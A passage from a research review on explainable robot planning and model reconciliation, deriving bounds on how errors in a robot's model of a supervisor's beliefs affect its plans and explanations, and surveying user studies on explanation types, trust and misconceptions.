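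Trust in a flawed explanation seems to depend on whether people notice the flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into chains of reasoning that an AI model gave for its judgments. People who spotted an error reported much less agreement and trust. Those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who saw sound reasoning. If the robot leaves out a fact, the supervisor has no faulty step to spot.

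In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Whether the robot was more or less transparent, participants tended to side with it, and they most often explained the disagreement by saying that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. The supervisor who correctly remembers the collapse of the middle corridor would be in the same position. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount with or without an explanation, then recovered better over time if the robot had given one. This recovery is welcome if the robot had a good reason to refuse, but the study measured trust, so it does not show whether an explanation for a bad refusal would have worked just as well.

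Experience may not correct misplaced trust if people never find out when the adviser was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI advisers argued for true or false claims. When people got no feedback on their answers, they found an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier trial as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims had an advantage over false ones only in real conversations with people who were already confident of the right answer.

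A supervisor who sees the robot arrive learns that its route was passable. She does not see what would have happened on the other routes, so if the robot was wrong to call its plan the best, she may never find out.

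## How much error in the assumed model do the methods tolerate on paper?

A robot's estimate of what a person believes will never be exactly right, so its designer needs to know how wrong it can be before the robot's choices get worse. Planning papers mostly leave this question open because they usually assume the person's mental model is known. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for assistive robots.

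There seems to be no published analysis of how explicable planning or model reconciliation degrades as the assumed model gets worse. The bounds derived below are therefore original, and they rest only on the standard definitions. The nearest published results are for related problems.

### Small errors in cost

Suppose that for every plan the robot can execute, the cost in the assumed model, A, is within e of the cost in the mental model, H. Let π_A be the executable plan with the lowest cost in A, which the robot chooses. Let π_H be the one with the lowest cost in H, which it should have chosen. Then

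C(π_A, H) ≤ C(π_A, A) + e ≤ C(π_H, A) + e ≤ C(π_H, H) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no executable plan costs less than π_A in A. Subtracting C*(H) from both ends turns the costs into inexplicability scores, so the robot's choice scores at most 2e worse than the best executable plan.

Suppose the robot assumes that the supervisor puts the middle corridor at 6 and the long one at 9, but she actually puts them at 8 and 7 because she expects a queue in the middle one. Here e is 2, so the loss can be at most 4. The robot takes the middle corridor and loses 1. It could lose the full 4 if it assumed she put both corridors at 7 when she actually put them at 9 and 5, because it might then choose the one she put at 9.

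The robot can also check its choice without knowing H. If its chosen plan beats every other executable plan by more than 2e in A, it is the best plan in H too. In the first example the lead is 3, so the choice is safe if e is below 1.5.

The same argument applies to a robot that weighs its own costs against the person's expectations. Sreedharan and colleagues' textbook combines the two in a weighted sum. If the inexplicability score has weight w, the total is at most 2we worse than the best achievable. Giving more weight to the person's expectations therefore also makes the robot more sensitive to errors about them.

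It covers explanations too. If the robot's corrections make its plan optimal in A, and every plan's cost in A after the corrections is within e of its cost in H, then the robot's plan looks at most 2e worse to the person than the best plan she can think of. Here the limit must also hold for plans the robot cannot execute, since she may be thinking of one of those.

The bound becomes less useful if e grows with plan length. If the robot is wrong about each action's cost by up to 0.5, then e can reach 10 for a plan of 20 actions, and the bound on the loss is 20. If the errors are proportional to cost, the relative loss has a bound that doesn't depend on plan length. For example, if every plan's cost in A is within 10% of its cost in H, the chosen plan costs at most 1.1/0.9 times as much in H as the best plan, or about 22% more.

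### One wrong precondition

Now suppose the robot has every cost right and knows which corridors the supervisor thinks are clear. She knows that only the short one is blocked, but she also believes that entering the middle corridor requires a permit, which the robot does not have. Neither the robot's model nor A contains this rule.

The middle corridor costs 6 in A but is impossible in H, so its cost in H is infinite. No finite e covers the difference, so the bound guarantees nothing. The robot takes the middle corridor and gets an infinite score, when it could have scored 0.

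Replacing infinity with a large penalty does not make the guarantee useful. If an impossible plan is given a cost of 100, then e is 100 − 6 = 94 and the bound allows a loss of 188. The actual loss is 100 − 9 = 91, so the bound holds, but it would permit almost any choice.

Measuring the distance between plans by the actions they share keeps the loss finite, since the distance runs only from 0 (the same actions) to 1 (none in common). But if one precondition in the assumed model is wrong, the robot can predict a distance of 0 when the true distance is 1. This happens when the robot thinks the supervisor expects the middle route but she expects the long route, which shares no actions with it.

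The number of wrong entries is a poor guide for the same reason. One wrong entry out of 200 can send the robot into a corridor that the supervisor thinks is closed to it, while dozens of wrong entries about a floor the robot never visits may do no harm.

### Saying too much and saying too little

For explanations, the effect of a factual error depends on its direction. Let D be the set of entries on which the supervisor's model and the robot's differ, and D_A the set on which the robot assumes they differ. The robot can offer corrections only from D_A.

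If the robot's only error is that it underestimates what she knows, D_A contains all of D plus some extra entries. A model patch explanation gives her all of D_A, which turns her model into the robot's own, where the plan is optimal.

A minimally monotonic explanation is just as safe. The user's real model is the assumed one with some corrections already made, and a monotonic explanation by definition stays valid after any further true corrections. A minimally complete explanation can fail in this case, as it did when the Fetch's user already knew about the lowered torso.

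If the robot overestimates her knowledge, D contains an entry that D_A does not, and no explanation the robot can build will mention it. The effect depends on which entry is missing from D_A. If she wrongly thinks the short corridor is clear and the robot assumes she knows it isn't, the middle route looks wasteful to her by 2. If the missing entry is the imaginary permit, the route still looks impossible to her after any explanation.

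| Explanation | Robot only underestimates her knowledge | Robot overestimates her knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | always works, with repetition | can fail |
| Minimally monotonic | always works, perhaps with repetition | can fail |
| Minimally complete | can fail | can fail |

When a robot chooses an explicable plan, it is also safer to err toward an assumed model A that is stricter than H, meaning that every plan possible in A is also possible in H at the same cost. The robot then cannot pick a plan the person thinks is impossible. If it wrongly assumes that the supervisor thinks the middle corridor is blocked, it takes the long one, and she sees a detour that costs 3 more than necessary. If it wrongly assumes that she thinks the corridor is open, it takes a route she thinks is impossible, and the score is infinite. But if A rules out every route the robot can take, the robot has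 no plan to choose.

### Degrees of belief

The infinite scores come from treating each belief as all or nothing. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person's model with a list of statements, each weighted by how firmly she holds it. A possible world assigns true or false to every basic fact. Its probability is proportional to exp(W), where W is the total weight of the statements that hold in it. A world that conflicts with a belief is therefore less likely but not impossible.

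Their worked example uses abstract letters, but it can be restated with the corridor building. The robot has a pass, and a pass opens the middle corridor. The supervisor correctly believes that the robot is on loan, and wrongly believes that robots on loan have no pass. Each belief has a weight of 2. She has no opinion on what a pass does, so she gives the robot an even chance of getting in.

Telling her that it has a pass, and that a pass opens the corridor, would raise this chance to 100% if she accepted both statements. But before she hears them, she gives only a 9% chance to both being true. The robot therefore also tells her that the rule about loaned robots is wrong, which raises the 9% to 50%. Vasileiou and colleagues score the explanation by adding two gains,

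log₂(1/0.5) + log₂(0.5/0.09) = 1 + 2.47 = 3.47.

The first term measures how much the new facts support the conclusion. The second measures how much easier those facts are to believe once she drops the conflicting rule. A smaller third term, with an adjustable weight, favours statements she already finds plausible.

Vasileiou and colleagues do not analyse errors in the weights, but their formula implies a limit. If the robot's weights are wrong by a total of s, its estimate of the odds of any statement is wrong by a factor of at most exp(s). Leaving out a belief counts as an error equal to its weight, so a robot that did not know about the supervisor's rule could be wrong by a factor of at most exp(2), or about 7.4. Here it would give a 25% chance to both facts instead of 9%. This error is moderate, but the robot would detect no conflict and so would not mention the rule. The framework also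 allows beliefs with infinite weight, for which the error is again unlimited.

The framework takes the list of beliefs as given, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave learning it to future work. Their tests varied how much the human's model differed from the robot's. They made simulated human models by deleting between 10% and 50% of the robot's statements and altering others. As the difference increased, explanations grew longer, and the number of planning problems solved within 500 seconds fell from 28 of 37 to 24. The program always had the correct list of beliefs, so the tests measured how the method copes with people who know less than the robot, but not how it copes with a wrong estimate of what people know.

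### When the robot draws the conclusions

Researchers have studied errors in a human model more thoroughly in reward inference, where a robot infers what a person wants from what she does. The robot needs a model of how people choose, usually Boltzmann rationality, in which people take better actions more often, but not always.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with bad news. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of the person, any set of recorded actions and any margin, however small. There is then a possible person who fits four conditions:

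- Her behaviour differs from the assumed model by less than the margin, measured by KL divergence in the worst case.
- The recorded actions are the ones she was most likely to take.
- The robot follows the standard method and picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.
- Its squared error is still more than half of the largest one possible.

The proof constructs this person by modifying the assumed model. It picks a reward far from the one the robot will infer and, under that reward only, makes her much more likely to take actions in tiny windows around the recorded ones. The windows are so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, yet they contain every recorded action. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since real biases are not arranged around whatever the robot happens to record.

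They then prove a more hopeful result, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has lost its appeal does not regain it. With a constant c that measures how strongly the condition holds,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. But the condition can fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

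Like the 2e bound, this bound guarantees nothing if the assumed model rules out something the person does, because the KL divergence is then infinite. Boltzmann models avoid this because they give every action some probability.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship with simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. They also recorded 10 real people playing a spacecraft landing game. Players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues fitted one model to all 10 players, and the error in the reward shrank as they moved the robot's assumed model towards it in steps. However, the steps led to the right answer by design. A real designer may fix one part of a model and break another, which the test does not cover.

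Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that a robot that knows how a person is irrational can learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. The harm comes from a mismatch between the robot's model of the person and how she actually behaves. How much harm it does depends partly on how researchers measure the mismatch. Hong and colleagues point to earlier work in which inference was unstable under one measure of distance between models and stable under another.

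### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about what a person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

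The test used four simulated grids in which some squares contained lava. A simulated person chose the best path available to her, and the robot inferred her preferences from that choice while assuming that she had a different set of paths to choose from. Regret is how much less reward the robot gets than it would have if it had assumed the right set. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

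| Was the best path open to her? | Paths the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | only some of hers | 0.04 |
| Yes | all of hers and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | some of hers and some others | −0.001 |
| No | all of hers and more | 0.228 |
| No | some of hers and some others | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The worst failures are in the last row, where regret reached 24.7. In one example, the person had only two paths, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The set of paths the robot assumed she had included that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse path she had rejected, so the robot concluded that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

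The regrets in the first two rows are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would choose the same path from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero when both orders are equally likely. Real biases usually run in one direction, so a designer can't rely on this cancellation. In a further test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end", and the regret was 0.666.

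Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set. For explanations, this is good advice when the set contains the alternatives the person might have in mind. An explanation that rules out every better route she could think of also works if she has thought of only one, and it takes only a few extra words. But for its own plan, the robot needs to make the opposite assumption, that she doubts every step she might doubt. The test for a conformant explanation already combines both assumptions by using the most and least permissive candidate models.

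### When the person draws the conclusions

These results come from reward inference, in which the robot interprets the person, so they do not carry over directly to explanation, where the person does the interpreting. If a robot sees a person do something its model rules out, it knows that the model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on some safe behaviour. A robot that explains itself only predicts what the person will conclude, so it gets no such warning unless she says or does something in response. Hong and colleagues' linear bound also applies to the robot's own calculation, so it does not limit how far a person's conclusions may stray.

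*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match. In its model, an algorithm decides which facts a person will see, and she interprets them by her own beliefs. In one example, a doctor predicts a patient's risk from three test results. The true weights of the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Her mean squared error is 0.2525 if she sees all three results, 0.14 if she sees none, and 0.0925 if she sees only the second and third. Seeing the first test increases her error, even though it is the most informative, because she overrates it so much.

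The algorithm needs an estimate of her beliefs to make this choice, and Noti and colleagues bound the loss when the estimate is wrong. They calculate how far the error can raise or lower the apparent value of each test. The loss is at most the sum of these amounts over the tests that the algorithm wrongly included or left out. The argument has the same form as the one for the 2e bound, but with a separate error for each test.

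Suppose the doctor can order only one test. The first would give her an error of 0.3 and the second an error of 0.1. If the algorithm assumes that she gives the first test a weight of 0.6 when she really gives it 0.8, it still picks the second test and there is no loss. If it assumes 0.5, the first test looks slightly better, and the loss jumps to 0.2. Noti and colleagues' limit for this case is 0.21. Because the loss stays at zero until the ranking changes, a long record of good choices gives little indication of how close the estimate is to a threshold.

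The robot's errors about a person's starting beliefs matter less if she learns. Suppose each later decision counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If she corrects a belief after using it once, the robot's error about that belief counts once, whereas it would count ten times as much if she never learned. The robot also has to estimate how fast she learns, and Noti and colleagues show that a mistake in this estimate matters most when her initial beliefs are far from the truth.

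These bounds stay finite because the doctor's beliefs are numbers that she multiplies and adds. The bounds also assume that the algorithm knows how she combines those numbers. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a program is wrong about how a person reasons. A policy summary shows a few examples of what a program does, chosen so that a person can work out the rest. Some methods choose examples for a viewer who infers the program's goals and then predicts which actions would serve those goals. The paper adds a method for a viewer who reasons by imitation, expecting the program to do in a new situation what it did in similar ones.

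The two viewers need different examples. If a robot takes the long corridor once because the others are blocked, a viewer who infers goals may conclude that it wants a clear route. A viewer who imitates may expect the robot to take the long corridor every day, and would need to see it on a day when the middle corridor was open.

Simulated viewers reconstructed the program's behaviour less well when the summary was designed for the other type of viewer. A study with human participants found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that matching the summary to how they reason can improve their performance. A robot could therefore have an accurate list of a person's beliefs and still choose the wrong examples for her, and examples that suit her in one task may not suit her in another.

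## What did people do in the studies, and does it match the theory?

Researchers had defined model reconciliation and developed algorithms for it before anyone tested it on people. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran what they believed were the first such tests. They used the search-and-rescue setting, and the robot's map differed from the commander's only in where the rubble was.

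### When people write the explanations

In the first study, people played the robot. Each participant saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to their teammate's map. They had to convince the teammate that the plan would work and that no better one existed, by marking corrections on the teammate's map. Twelve people had only that instruction, and ten others also had to use as little information as they thought necessary. Everyone explained 12 plans. The participants were students who had answered a departmental email, and the researchers excluded five others who misunderstood the task.

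Chakraborti and colleagues then sorted the explanations by hand into the formal types. People who weren't told to be brief mostly wrote model patch explanations, which give every difference between the maps, while those who were told to be brief mostly wrote minimally complete ones.

Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that people prefer minimally complete explanations when communication is limited. But the instructions to the brief group come close to the definition of a minimally complete explanation. The result therefore shows that people can find such an explanation, but not that they would choose to. Finding one takes a planner a long search. The other group, a better guide to what people do unprompted, said more than the theory requires. The researchers suggest that this was because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time.

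Afterwards, most of the people who had not been told to be brief agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain their plans. They were less sure that corrections were sufficient, and many had added written notes. Those told to be brief were less confident overall, but they were also surer that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

Some explanations fitted none of the formal types. Several participants corrected the map and also compared the cost of the plan with the cost of the alternatives. The basic theory doesn't include such comparisons, because it assumes that a listener with the right map can work out the costs herself. Some participants argued against the particular routes they thought their teammate had in mind, whereas a minimally complete explanation has to rule out every better route.

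Others left out corrections that a teammate could pick up by watching. A supervisor who sees the robot leave the far end of the middle corridor can work out that rubble did not block the corridor. An explanation given after the trip can therefore be shorter than one given before it, as long as she saw the trip and drew the right conclusion.

### Judging the robot's plans for points

In the second study, 27 people played the commander on the same 12 maps. They knew their map might differ from the robot's. They asked the robot for a plan and had to say whether it was the best possible plan or merely one that worked. If they were unsure, they could pass or request an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map.

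Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for an explanation and none for passing. They would have lost 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, but none of the plans was impossible. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

On six of the maps, the robot always showed its own optimal plan. Participants who asked for an explanation got a minimally complete, plan patch or model patch explanation, chosen at random. On the other six maps, the robot sometimes showed either a balanced plan with a shorter explanation or a fully explicable plan. Participants who asked about a fully explicable plan got an empty explanation.

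People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly afterwards, but this is weak evidence that they used it. After a minimally complete or model patch explanation, the correct answer was always that the plan was the best. Only a plan patch could leave a better route open, which it did on five of the maps (the paper gives four in another place). If the three types came up equally often, calling every explained plan the best would have been right in 31 of 36 cases, or 86%. The plan patches on those five maps are a better test, and participants generally answered correctly there too. They were evidently reading the corrections and not just accepting whatever the robot had explained.

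### Questions about plans that already looked best

Participants asked for an explanation much less often when a plan was the best one on their own map, but they still asked for one about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues say this is because the scoring rewarded caution and because people find it hard to check whether a route is optimal.

The points support the first reason. Suppose a player thinks that the plan is the best with probability p. Saying so without an explanation earns, on average,

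50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20 points.

If an explanation would settle the matter, asking for it earns 50 − 5 = 45 points, so asking is the better choice unless p is above 65/70, or about 93%. The 400-point penalty strengthens the case for asking, since even a 2% suspicion that the plan is impossible lowers the expected score by 8 points. A player who requested an explanation for every plan and answered every question correctly scored 12 × 45 = 540, exactly the threshold for the largest bonus.

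So a participant who found the plan 90% convincing had good reason to ask. The requests don't show that a third of these plans puzzled people, only that participants could be unsure about a plan with an inexplicability score of 0. The definition of explicability assumes that the commander knows the plan is the best on her map, but participants had to work that out themselves.

The estimate is also rough because it comes from only about 13 requests in 40 cases. If the cases were independent, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The same people supplied several cases each, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

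An empty explanation, one with no corrections, could also leave a participant with a false belief. On average, the explicable plans had about three times the cost of the robot's optimal plans. A participant who received an empty explanation for an explicable plan and concluded that the plan was the best would probably have been wrong about the actual building, even though the plan was the best on her own map.

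### Plans that went part of the way

Participants asked for explanations of balanced plans (average cost 8.5) about as often as for the robot's optimal plans (5.5). Chakraborti and colleagues point out that both kinds look suboptimal to the person, so she sees no difference between them until she reads the explanation.

With the average plan costs and numbers of corrections on these maps, the formula for balanced plans gives totals of 2.5 for the robot's optimal plan, 1 + 3α for the balanced plan and 10.5α for the explicable plan, which had a plan cost of 16. The balanced plan has the lowest total when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5. These totals leave out the interruption when a person stops to ask about a plan. If each request counts as much as three corrections, and people ask about two thirds of the plans that look suboptimal and one third of the explicable ones, interruptions add 2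 to the totals for the optimal and balanced plans but only 1 to the total for the explicable plan. The balanced plan then has the lowest total only when α is between about 0.27 and 0.5.

The request rate for balanced plans comes from just 25 cases, so its margin of error could be as large as 20 percentage points. The costs may not be strictly comparable either, because balanced and explicable plans appeared on only some of the maps.

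Participants also differed in how often they asked for explanations. Their request rates seemed to have two peaks, one for people who asked about most of the plans that looked wrong to them and one for people who risked not asking. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the robot should learn α separately for each person. If there really are two groups, a value of α set for the average participant would suit neither, much as the averaged model suited neither Ann nor Ben. With only 27 people, however, two peaks can easily appear by chance. The difference may also reflect how people felt about losing points, in which case it would be a poor guide to how many explanations they would want from a robot at work.

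### What the design settled in advance

Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot increased during the study. But every plan they saw would have worked, so someone who trusted the robot blindly would have had the same experience as someone who checked each route. The rise in trust therefore doesn't show whether that trust was well placed.

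The samples were small and narrow. The 22 people in the first study were students, and 22 of the 27 in the second were men, with ages ranging from 19 to 31. Unlike a real commander, the participants had no other duties, so a long explanation might have been much less of a burden for them.

The main limitation for studying robots that may be wrong about people is that participants got their mental model from a map on the screen. The robot computed its explanations from the same map, so its assumed model had the facts right. Unless participants misread the map, the robot could not tell them something they already knew or overlook a mistaken belief. Their reasoning could still differ from the planner's, and the requests about explicable plans suggest that it did. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues say that studies have found these explanations useful in many scenarios even though people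 are not perfectly rational. This study supports that claim for people whose beliefs the robot knows.

### Facts that count the same on paper

The two maps differed only in the starting state. Chakraborti and colleagues say this makes no difference to their algorithm, which treats all corrections alike, whether they concern the state of the world, the robot's goal, or what its actions require and do. It may matter to people, though. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, tested how much importance people attach to each kind of correction and found that they preferred explanations about the effects of actions.

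This matters when several minimally complete explanations are equally short and the robot has to pick one. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) calls for research on choosing among them. A robot could break ties in favour of effects. But people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them understand the plan any better, and the correction they like most may not address their mistake.

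### Knowing the facts and using them

The way the robot presents a correction also matters. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) compared text explanations with visual versions of the same explanations. The task was to deliver a package between two cities using trucks and aeroplanes. The visual version showed the vehicles and the package moving, and highlighted the conditions that each step of the plan failed to meet.

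Kumar and colleagues gave each participant a faulty description of the task so that the researchers would know the participant's mental model. Some descriptions left out the rule that planes fly only between hubs, and others gave the wrong starting location for the package. Participants first made a plan based on this description, with a button to test whether the plan worked. They then learned that the description contained errors, received the explanation, answered seven questions about it and corrected their plan without the test button.

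| | Visual explanation | Text explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 87 | 83 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Corrected their plan | 70.1% | 62.7% |
| Corrected their plan, computer science background only | 80.0% | 58.5% |

The difference in understanding was statistically significant (p = 0.022 in a 2021 version of the paper, which analysed one participant fewer), but the difference in corrected plans was not (p = 0.303). The visual group had also used the display while making their first plan, so they may have understood the task better before they received the explanation.

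About a third of the participants (57 of 170) could not produce a working plan after the program told them exactly what was wrong with their information. In model reconciliation, a person with a correct model finds the best plan, not just a working one. The 2021 version mentions 11 people who answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still failed to correct their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors. These people may instead have understood the correction but been unable to work out what it meant for their plan.

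People also scored slightly higher when the error was about the package's location than when it was about the missing rule, by about 0.6 points with the visual version and 0.5 with text. Kumar and colleagues see little difference between the two kinds of error and report no test of it. If the difference is real, errors about the starting state, the only kind in the search-and-rescue studies, may be easier to explain.

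The researchers excluded 30 of the 200 participants for failing the first planning task or the attention checks. They explain that the algorithms assume a known mental model, so they had to exclude anyone who couldn't plan with the faulty description. This helped keep the assumed model accurate, but a real robot cannot exclude the 15% of people who don't fit its estimate. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that the test button helped people pass the first task without much understanding, so some of the remaining participants may not have fitted the assumed model either.

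The two versions of the paper define the person's model differently. In the 2021 version, it is the robot's approximation of the human's model, and in the 2022 version, it is the human's approximation of the robot's model. These are A and H in the corridor example, where the difference between them causes the problem. The change in definition did not affect the results because the researchers had made the two models identical.

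The 2021 version also helps explain a discrepancy in the search-and-rescue study. Chakraborti and colleagues base their request rates on 382, 25 and 40 cases, a total of 447, but 27 people judging 12 maps each could supply only 324. Kumar and colleagues report 39 participants in the published version of that research. If each judged 12 maps, there would be 468 cases, enough to include the 447. The reported rates may therefore come from more people than the paper describes.

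### Guessing wrong on purpose

Smith and Zhang, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), deliberately gave a robot a wrong model of a person's attitude to risk. With the wrong model, the team performed worse and people trusted the robot less. However, the error was about how a person weighs risks, not about what she believes the robot can do.

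A larger experiment studied explanations from a recommendation program rather than a robot. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The program recommended an exercise and explained why it was better than the one "many people" would choose.

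For one group, a model trained on earlier participants' choices predicted that alternative. For another, the program picked the alternative at random but still presented it as many people's choice. A third group entered their own choice first, and the program argued against it. A fourth group received a recommendation with only the reasons in its favour, and a fifth received no help. The analysis covered 628 people. The table gives their accuracy on five new tasks done without help, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

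| What the explanation argued against | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| No recommendation or explanation | 32% |
| Nothing, only reasons for the recommendation | 39% |
| A random alternative | 41% |
| The participant's own choice | 43% |
| The predicted choice of an average person | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations aimed at the predicted choice than from one-sided ones (p = 0.02). Explanations aimed at a random alternative lost most of that advantage, but the difference between the predicted and random versions was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was often a reasonable choice. A random medical treatment usually would not be, so a bad guess could matter more in medicine, although a doctor would also spot it more easily.

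Even the predicted alternative was a crude estimate, because the program used one model for everybody and people's choices varied widely. When its recommendation was right, the program always argued against the wrong answer its model rated most likely, so people who would have chosen correctly got an argument against a mistake they wouldn't have made. The comparison is therefore between a poor estimate and almost no estimate, and an accurate model of each person might do better.

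However, the group whose real choice the program used learned no more than the group whose choice it guessed. The first group also felt less competent and less in control, probably because the program was criticising a decision they had just made. Accurate information about a person was evidently not the only thing that mattered.

Participants reported the same experience whether the program had predicted the alternative or picked it at random, though those given random picks seem to have learned a little less. This is a problem for a robot that relies on people's dissatisfaction to learn that its estimate is wrong, as Chakraborti and colleagues proposed.

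### Assumptions and observations

The formal work also treats extra information as a burden. In the search-and-rescue study, people who were told every difference could judge the plans, and the researchers do not report that the longer explanations did worse. Participants in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* rated a richer explanation style as more complete than a sparser one (p = 0.046 after correction), though the style they liked best balanced detail with clarity. Neither result concerns facts that people already knew. The personalised system by Gebellí and colleagues is meant to shorten explanations of such facts, but it is also instructed to refer back to what the user knows and, after several weeks, to mention when it explained it. No one has tested whether users mind this deliberate repetition.

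| Formal assumption | What people did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that is optimal in the person's model needs no explanation | They asked less often about such plans, but still about a third of the time, with points that rewarded caution (Chakraborti and colleagues). Surprise made people want explanations (Wang and colleagues). | Partial |
| Going part of the way towards the person's expectation helps | They asked about balanced plans as often as about the robot's optimal ones, though the explanations were shorter (Chakraborti and colleagues). | Shorter explanations, but no fewer requests |
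| Minimal explanations suffice | They judged plans correctly after them, but gave every difference when writing their own, unless they had to be brief (Chakraborti and colleagues). | Good for judging a plan, doubtful for satisfying people |
| Redundancy annoys | Adding a redundant action lowered usefulness ratings only slightly, with no significance test (Wang and colleagues). | Not tested directly |
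| Corrections of the same length are equivalent | They preferred corrections about the effects of actions (Zahedi and colleagues) and understood the same correction better with a visual display (Kumar and colleagues). | Poor |
| A person with the right facts finds the best plan | A third could not produce even a working plan after the explanation (Kumar and colleagues). | Poor |
| The robot knows the person's mental model | Researchers supplied the mental model themselves. When a program guessed at random what people would choose, they may have learned less, but felt no difference (Buçinca and colleagues). | Built into most of the studies |

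## What can a robot do when it does not know what the person believes?

In the search-and-rescue study, the robot had an exact copy of the commander's map. A robot outside the laboratory has no such copy, so it must either do without an assumed model of the person's beliefs or build one from what she says. Conditional explanations help, but they only ask about beliefs that the designer has marked as uncertain. Other methods let the person bring up her beliefs herself.

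### Proposals and replies

Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, replace the assumed model with an exchange of messages. The robot starts by stating its best plan without any corrections. The person then gives one of four replies:

- She accepts the plan, because she can find no better one.
- She already knew some of the facts the robot told her.
- The plan would fail, and she names the step and the condition that would stop it.
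- She has a shorter plan, which she describes.

If the person already knew a fact, the robot leaves it out of later proposals. If she says a step would fail, the robot looks for a correction to her model that would make the step possible. If she has a shorter plan, the robot works out why that plan would fail in its own model. If several corrections are possible, the robot queues every combination of them and tries the shortest first. Five possible corrections give 31 combinations.

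This exchange solves the original corridor example. The robot says it will take the middle corridor, the supervisor replies that rubble blocks it, and the robot tells her that it is clear. The robot never mentions the short corridor, which she already knows about.

The exchange can also end while the person is still wrong about something. In one of Ho and Tran's examples, block A sits on block B and the goal is to put B on A, which takes four steps. The person doesn't know that the robot must hold a block before stacking it, that a block must have nothing on top before the robot can pick it up, or that the robot can unstack a block only from the block it sits on. When she proposes a one-step plan, the robot tells her the first rule, and when she then proposes a two-step plan, it tells her the second. Her best plan now also has four steps, so she agrees. Neither of them notices that she still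 doesn't know the third rule. Her mistake shows up only in a different problem, when she plans to unstack a block from one it isn't on.

Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 standard planning problems, each with six kinds of change to the person's model. A second program played the person. The exchanges took one to seven rounds and lasted from 2 seconds to 69 minutes. Planning took most of that time, and in the slowest case everything else took four seconds. The number of rounds is a poor measure of the burden on the listener, since one three-round exchange ended with an explanation of 41 corrections.

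The program playing the person could find the best plan in its model and name the exact condition that blocked a step. Kumar and colleagues found that people are less reliable planners. Ho and Tran also assume that both sides are truthful, that messages always get through, and that the two share a vocabulary. A supervisor who thinks the robot needs a permit can say so only if the robot has a term for permits. They measure a plan's cost by its number of steps, so the method cannot correct a mistaken belief about the cost of an action.

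### Arguing until neither side has anything to add

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, instead want the person to understand the robot's decision, whether or not she agrees with it. The robot and the person each have a list of logical statements that the other can't see. The person's list contains what she thinks the robot knows.

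The protocol has four moves. Only the person can query (ask for a reason), and only the robot can support (give one). Either side can refute a statement with a counterargument, or say that it understands once it has no other move. Nobody may repeat an argument and the lists are finite, so the dialogue always ends.

Their worked example uses abstract letters, but it can be restated for the corridor building. The robot has seven statements:

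- It is Sunday.
- Rubble blocks the short corridor.
- On a Sunday when the short corridor is blocked, the middle one is the best route.
- The builders have finished in the middle corridor.
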